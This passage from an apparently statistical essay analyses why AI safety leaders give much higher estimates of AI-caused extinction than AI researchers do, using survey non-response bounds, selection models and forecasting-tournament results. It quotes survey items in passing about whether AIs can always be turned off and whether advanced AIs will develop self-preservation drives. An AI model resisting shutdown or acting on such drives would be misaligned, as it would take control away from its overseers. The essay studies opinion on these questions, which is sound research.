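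This makes it unlikely that people deeply worried about AI risk produced the 5% figure. It is weaker evidence that people's views had no effect on whether they answered, because the group excludes those who have thought hard about AI risk and dismissed it, like some of the survey's critics. Such people may be common among non-respondents.

The median is also imprecise, because people tend to answer in round numbers. About a fifth of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of these answers were probably exactly 5%. If estimates have the reference spread, everyone's answer could move down by nearly 0.5 in log-odds, or up by about 0.7, before the median left that range. Two groups with the same median of 5% could therefore hold noticeably different beliefs.

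Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment. It is unclear how strongly thinking about the subject is associated with worry, because two of the paper's tables conflict on the broader question about extremely bad outcomes. In one, 71% of this group gave more than 10%, while in the other, people who had thought more gave a median of 5%.

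### Pressing non-respondents for an answer

An earlier survey shows how much response rates can vary between groups with different views. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 and asked about the long-run impact of AI that can do most human jobs. They had organised or hosted the conferences that two of the groups attended.

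| Group | Invited | Response rate | Average chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |

The groups with the highest response rates were also the most worried. Müller and Bostrom report an average of 18% across all respondents. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who answered, lowers the average to about 12%. That adjustment can't correct for differences within each group between the people who answered and those who didn't.

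The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether other non-respondents shared his doubts, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from the philosophy conference and the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to respond. Of the three who replied, the two highly cited authors expected human-level AI sooner than their group's average, and the third person's dates were mixed.

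Müller and Bostrom personally appealed to 28 non-respondents, and three replied. They found no sign that non-respondents expected AI later, but acknowledged that the sample was very small. They compared the three with the original respondents only on when AI would arrive, so the results don't show whether non-respondents were less worried about it. The 25 who did not reply may also differ from the three who did.

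### Bounds that need no model

The economist Charles Manski showed how much analysts can learn from a survey without assuming anything about the people who didn't answer. They calculate the result twice, first giving the missing people the lowest possible answers and then the highest. The true value must lie between the two results, apart from sampling error.

In the 2023 survey, 15% of those invited answered, and 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If none of the non-respondents would have done the same, the share among everyone invited is 0.15 × 38%, or about 6%. If all of them would have, it is 6% plus the missing 85%, or about 91%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share who didn't answer, so inviting more people doesn't by itself narrow it. When fewer than half answer, the median for everyone invited could be any value. If a field makes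 up 2% of a wider pool, a survey of that field would leave a range of 98 percentage points for the pool, even if everyone in the field answered.

The extremes are unrealistic because they require all the non-respondents to agree with each other, but they show how much any narrower conclusion depends on assumptions. One simple assumption is how much more likely worried people were to answer. If those who would give at least 10% were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share is 23% instead of 38%. If they were half as likely, it is 55%. For the true share to be only 5%, they would have to be nearly 12 times as likely to answer.

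The largest demographic difference the team found was a factor of about 1.6, for people in industry. If worry had an effect of that size, the true share would be 28% or 50%, depending on whether worry made people more or less likely to respond. In a survey about AI risk, worry could affect response more than a person's employer does, but the vague invitation makes a factor of 12 hard to believe.

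A better version of Müller and Bostrom's follow-up could narrow the bounds. Suppose researchers picked 200 non-respondents at random and offered each of them $500. This would cost at most $100,000, about as much as paying 2,000 people $50 each. If 70% accepted, only 30% of the 85% who didn't respond would still be unknown. The distance between the bounds would fall from 85 percentage points to about 26, with a sampling error of up to about six points on each bound.

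### Finding a variable that affects who joins

Researchers can change who answers a survey by paying people to respond, but they can't easily change who enters a field. If they only want the average belief among potential entrants, they can survey that pool directly, without Heckman's method. They need an exclusion restriction to find out how much of the field's higher average comes from selection and how much from influence or learning after people join.

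The variable would have to make some people more likely to join without any connection to how worried they are. An unexpected change in safety salaries could qualify, but the more obvious candidates all have problems:

| Candidate | Why it affects who joins | Why it may be related to belief |
|---|---|---|
| Living near a safety research group | Jobs and contacts are easier to find | The group persuades its neighbours, and worried people move there |
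| Visa rules | Some people can't take jobs abroad | Estimates differ between regions, as in the 2023 survey |
| Finishing a degree during a hiring freeze | Fewer jobs are open | People who finish in different years have seen different AI news |
| Having a worried PhD supervisor | Supervisors recommend jobs | Supervisors also pass on arguments, and students choose them |

Fellowship cutoffs look better. If a training programme scores its applicants and admits everyone above a cutoff, researchers can compare people just above it with people just below it, much like the earlier comparison with applicants who narrowly missed out on safety jobs.

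In practice, the comparison would be weak because some rejected applicants join the field anyway and some fellows leave it. Suppose admission raises the chance of working in safety from 40% to 70%, and working in safety raises a person's estimate by 1.86 in log-odds, enough to explain the whole gap between 5% and 25%. The average difference between the two groups would be only 0.3 × 1.86, or 0.56. Researchers would need about 260 people on each side of the mark to detect it reliably, so they would probably have to combine several programmes or years. Many programmes also use interviews and personal judgement instead of a fixed mark, and selectors may prefer applicants who seem worried.

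Programmes with more good applicants than places could solve this last problem by choosing among similar applicants at random. The lottery would be a true exclusion restriction as long as losing it didn't itself put people off the subject. But it would cover only people interested enough to apply, and even a perfect lottery couldn't show whether a fellowship would raise their estimates by more or less than those of a typical member of the pool.

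## Whether selection alone can explain the gap between AI researchers and safety researchers

An admissions lottery would show directly how much working in AI safety changes people's estimates. Without one, researchers can only test this indirectly, by comparing surveys of AI researchers and safety researchers and checking whether the selection models could produce the safety researchers' answers from those of the AI researchers.

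### What each group estimated

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues gave random subsets of AI researchers three versions of a question about extinction. They also asked all the researchers how AI that outperforms people at every task would turn out in the long run. The table compares the researchers' answers with those of the safety leaders whom the organisers of the existential security summit surveyed in February 2026.

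| Group | Answers | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | 655 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers | 661 | The same with no time limit, because people can't control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI researchers | 2,704 | An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |
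| Safety leaders | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34.1% |

The middle half of the leaders' answers runs from 14% to 50%. The medians of 5% and 25% differ by 1.85 in log-odds. Grace ran another survey of AI researchers in 2024 but had not published the results by late October 2025.

Some of the gap may come from differences between the questions. The leaders' question doesn't mention AI, so it also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If other dangers account for five of the leaders' 25 percentage points, the gap in log-odds falls from 1.85 to 1.56. Their question's 2100 deadline has the opposite effect. Among the AI researchers, 47% put the chance at 10% or more when the question had no time limit, but only 41% did when it specified 100 years. If their answers vary as much as the reference pool's, that is a drop of about 0.37 in log-odds.

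Small changes in wording can also have illogical effects. The median probability was 5% for extinction caused by AI in any way, but 10% for extinction because people can't control AI, which is a narrower event. That difference is 0.75 in log-odds, or 40% of the gap between researchers and leaders. The true effect is probably smaller, because medians tend to jump between round numbers. The share who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, which suggests a shift of about 0.24 in log-odds. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

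Counting disempowerment as well as extinction may matter most to the gap. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, 15 experts on existential risk in general gave a median of 4.75% for human extinction from AI by 2100 (confidence interval 1.9% to 14%). They had also chosen to work on existential risks, but their median was far below the safety leaders' 25%. One safety leader put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Others disagreed about whether a future without humans in charge would count if it preserved human values.

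The two main surveys are also more than two years apart, and AI researchers may have become more worried since 2023. However, their answers changed surprisingly little between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that time and the researchers' forecast date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. Their mean estimate for extinction or disempowerment rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. If their median reached 10% by 2026, the gap with the leaders is 1.10 instead of 1.85.

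### Fitting a threshold to the leaders' answers

The reference case bases its pool on the 1,321 AI researchers. The middle half of the pool's estimates runs from 1% to 21%, a width of 20 percentage points, compared with 19 in the survey. With an entry threshold of 7%, the field's median is 25%, which matches the leaders' median. The threshold was set to produce this match, so the match is not evidence for the model. The other features of the leaders' answers are a better test, because there is nothing left to adjust in the model to fit them.

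Selection alone passes this test easily. The predicted mean is 34%, and the predicted middle half is 13% to 50%. The predicted standard deviation is 25 percentage points, and the actual one is 24. In a group of 59, about eight people should give 70% or more, and nine did.

However, 44% of the pool have estimates above 7%, and AI safety surely employs a much smaller share of the people who could do the work. If only 2% of the pool joins, 21 of every 22 people above the threshold must stay out for reasons unrelated to their estimates. In this version, nobody below 7% joins, however good the job is, and a person at 60% is no more likely to join than a person at 8%.

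The soft threshold, with 2% joining and a correlation of 0.32, also matches the leaders' median and mean, but it spreads the answers too widely. It predicts a standard deviation of about 2.3 in log-odds, while the leaders' middle half implies about 1.35. It also predicts that about 12 of the 59 leaders would answer below 5%, but none did. If the model were right, the chance of no answers below 5% would be about one in a million, or one in 13,000 if everyone between 3% and 5% rounded up.

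So a veto fits the leaders' answers much better than a soft threshold does, although a strict veto at the same level for everyone is hard to believe, because people's salaries and alternatives differ. At least one leader answered 5%, which is below the supposed cutoff of 7%. That cutoff is also uncertain, because with only 59 answers, chance alone could have put the median anywhere from about 18% to 36%. Fitting the model to those two medians gives thresholds of 4% and 14%. A threshold of 14% is unlikely, because a quarter of the leaders answered 14% or less.

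### The fit depends on the spread of the pool

The soft threshold fails only if the pool's estimates vary as widely as they do in the reference case, but the AI researchers' answers vary more on some questions than on others. On the question about long-run outcomes, their median was also 5%, but their mean was only 9%, and only one in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 25% or more. A normal curve in log-odds with a standard deviation of 1.44, instead of 2.4, reproduces both the mean and the one-in-ten share.

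This table compares the leaders' answers with four versions of the model, all set to give a median of 25%:

| | Mean | Middle half | Below 5%, out of 59 | 70% or more, out of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders' answers | 34% | 14–50% | 0 | 9 |
| Wide pool, veto below 7% | 34% | 13–50% | 0 | 8 |
| Wide pool, soft threshold | 35% | 7–61% | 12 | 12 |
| Narrow pool, veto below 15% | 30% | 19–36% | 0 | 1 |
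| Narrow pool, soft threshold | 30% | 13–44% | 4 | 4 |

With the narrow pool, the veto fails because it would have to exclude everyone below 15%, and more than a quarter of the leaders are below that. The soft threshold does reasonably well if 2% of the pool joins and the correlation between belief and inclination is 0.53, though it predicts too few very high answers.

The wide pool is probably the better choice, because it comes from a question closer to the one the leaders answered. The other question asked people to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have discouraged them from putting most of it on one outcome. But the same researchers answered both questions, so the spread of opinion in the pool depends partly on the form of the question. We therefore can't tell from the leaders' answers whether belief works as a veto or as one reason among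 many.

### How much learning could explain

Safety researchers may have higher estimates because they know more of the arguments. In 2023, AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. That difference is 0.63 in log-odds, about a third of the gap between researchers and leaders. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think more about the subject because they are already worried, so thinking about it could explain anywhere from none to all of the 0.63. The effect could be larger for safety researchers, since they have usually thought about the subject for years.

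Field's survey gives a second rough estimate. He asked AI experts how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. Among academics, 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 63% had at most heard of scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Suppose safety researchers are two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than academics are, and that familiarity causes worry. The correlation of −0.23 between knowing the term and calling catastrophic risks overstated then predicts that the two groups will differ by 0.46 standard deviations in how overstated they consider those risks. The actual difference was about 1.4, so familiarity would again explain about a third of it.

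Knowing one term is a crude measure of knowledge, and a better measure might explain more of the gap. Familiarity seems to matter more for some beliefs than for others. Of the people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. For instrumental convergence, 29% of those who knew it agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Reading may have changed people's minds about whether we can always turn AIs off, or people who already doubted it may have been more likely to read about AI safety.

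Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. In the 2023 survey, however, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues think these respondents may have been thinking of the general public, so the answers don't show that AI researchers would say the same of safety researchers.

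Arguments can change people's estimates quickly. The Harvard audience's mean estimate rose by 0.26 in log-odds in about an hour, which is a seventh of the gap between AI researchers and safety leaders. Familiarity with the subject didn't predict people's estimates beforehand, but afterwards the least familiar tended to give the highest ones, so a correlation between knowledge and worry can depend on what people have just heard. Kestin and Soares add that some attendees may have felt social pressure to report more concern, although the poll was anonymous. Longer exposure doesn't guarantee a larger effect. After eight weeks of argument in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the two sides' estimates were 20% and 0.12%.

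If learning raises people's estimates, selection accounts for less of the gap. Suppose everyone whose estimate is above 2.6% can join, and every member's estimate then rises by 0.63 in log-odds. The median is again 25%, and the lowest possible answer is about 5%, which is also the lowest answer the leaders gave.

### Colleagues and invitations

Influence between colleagues can explain why safety researchers agree with each other, but it can't by itself explain why they are worried. If the members of a group all move towards the group's average, their estimates get closer together but the average stays the same. A group recruited at random from the reference pool would therefore still average 5%, however much its members talked to each other.

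Influence can raise the average only if it comes from people who are more worried than those they influence. Suppose belief has no effect on who joins, but every member moves 44% of the way towards a shared view. To match the leaders' median and spread, that shared view would have to be 78%, which is higher than most of the leaders' own estimates. A simpler explanation is that worried people were more likely to join and their colleagues' views then kept them worried, though a few persuasive pessimists could have had this effect in the early days of the field.

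In that combination, selection explains the high average, and members' influence on one another explains why their views are so close. Applying the soft threshold to the wide pool gives the right median but a spread of 2.29, which is larger than the observed 1.35. If members then move 41% of the way towards their colleagues' average, the spread shrinks to the observed value.

The summit's invitations could also have narrowed the range of answers. Critics thought the invitations favoured one circle of AI safety, and one attendee thought that about half of five main groups in the field had a decent presence. Pause campaigners are probably more worried than average and academic machine learning researchers less worried, so inviting more of both might have widened the range without moving the median much.

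If the organisers mainly left out people with low estimates, the leaders' median exaggerates how worried the field is. For example, if the whole field averaged only about 9% and the organisers invited nobody below 5%, the median at the summit would still be 25%. This is also selection on belief, but most of it happens when the organisers choose whom to invite, rather than when people join the field.

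These three combinations do about as well as selection alone:

| | Mean | Middle half | Below 5%, out of 59 | 70% or more, out of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders' answers | 34% | 14–50% | 0 | 9 |
| Veto below 2.6%, then everyone learns | 35% | 11–54% | 1 | 9 |
| Soft threshold, then colleagues converge | 31% | 12–46% | 5 | 4 |
| Field averages 9%, no invitations below 5% | 34% | 11–53% | 0 | 9 |

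Selection alone could therefore explain the whole gap with plausible parameter values, but the model's fit doesn't show that it does. A model in which learning accounts for a third of the gap fits the same 59 answers just as well, and so does one in which safety researchers as a whole are hardly more worried than AI researchers. More answers from the same summit wouldn't distinguish these models, because they predict nearly the same distribution. A random sample of all safety researchers would test whether the summit's invitations favored more worried people, and estimates from before people joined the field would show how much learning contributes.

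### Beliefs that have little to do with risk

If people join safety research only because of their risk estimates, they should differ from the pool on other questions only to the extent that beliefs on those questions correlate with risk estimates.

The leaders' forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive allow a rough test of the selection explanation. The survey defined AGI as AI able to take over more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the leaders' median date for a 50% chance of it was 2033. Leaders who expected AGI sooner gave somewhat higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. By a rough calculation, each extra unit of risk in log-odds goes with a date about eight months earlier. The reference case's selection gap of 2.15 should then make the leaders' dates only about a year and a half earlier than the pool's.

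The actual difference is much larger. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116. These figures suggest that selection on risk can't explain much of the difference in timelines. They don't prove that something besides risk distinguishes the leaders, because the leaders' definition is easier to meet and AI progress since 2023 has probably brought many researchers' forecasts forward. People who expect AI soon may be more likely to join simply because the work seems urgent to them, whatever the chance of disaster.

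Selection on risk should have even less effect on another belief in Field's survey, that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients (beings whose own welfare matters). This belief barely correlated with other beliefs about AI. Even with a correlation of 0.2 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, selection on risk should separate safety researchers from academics by only about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. The observed gap was one point, with safety researchers averaging 4.29 and academics 3.29.

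| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 |

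The gap may exist because safety researchers come from, or join, a community with distinctive views on many subjects, including the welfare of AI systems. Those views could have attracted them to the field or spread among them afterwards. Either way, a model that treats risk as the only relevant belief would be too simple, because belonging to that community could partly explain both people's risk estimates and their decisions to join the field.

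The evidence is thin, however. Every average in the safety researchers' column matches a rounded multiple of one-seventh, so the column probably represents just seven people. With so few, the one-point difference on moral patients is only about twice its standard error, and because Field compared the groups on nine statements, one difference of that size could be due to chance. In the last row, academics hardly differed from safety researchers on whether safety work wastes time, so many people who think the risks are overstated apparently don't object to others working on them.

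### Have the more worried forecasters been more accurate?

If safety researchers are more worried because they understand AI better, they should also be better at predicting it. The 2022 tournament offers a limited test because it asked the same people about existential risk and about events that have since happened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers.

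On AI, experts did better than superforecasters, who had also given much lower estimates of extinction from AI. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but the experts did so by less. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
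| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' probabilities were between two and four times as high. The four questions aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would have done badly on all of them. Together, the answers therefore probably favour the experts by little more than a single answer would, or about 3 to 1, rather than the roughly 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the four ratios.

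The experts may also just expect technology to advance quickly. They made larger errors than the superforecasters on clean energy, where progress was slower than either group predicted. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect fast change would make the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on clean energy, even if they had no special understanding of AI.

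Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters from both groups did much better than educated members of the public but didn't beat a simple rule that continued existing trends.

Differences between individuals are more relevant here, because expertise varies within each group. People with high estimates of existential risk should have made more accurate short-run forecasts if their worry came from better understanding, and less accurate ones if it came from poor judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks, none statistically significant.

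This result fits the basic model of selection, which assumes that the people who worry most are neither better nor worse informed than others, but it is weak evidence for that assumption. With 169 participants, the tournament could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.15. Many of the resolved questions weren't about AI, and skill at predicting renewable energy may have little to do with understanding AI. None of the resolved AI questions tested what safety researchers claim to know most about, such as whether people could control a system more capable than themselves.

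Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between forecasters. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, so much of the error on these questions must have differed from person to person. Combining forecasts should help less in a self-selected field, where people's errors are more likely to lean the same way.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. Either result would mainly test beliefs about the speed of AI progress, which account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates among the safety leaders.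 Even a clear win for the experts would therefore be weak evidence about whether the more worried people are right about the danger.
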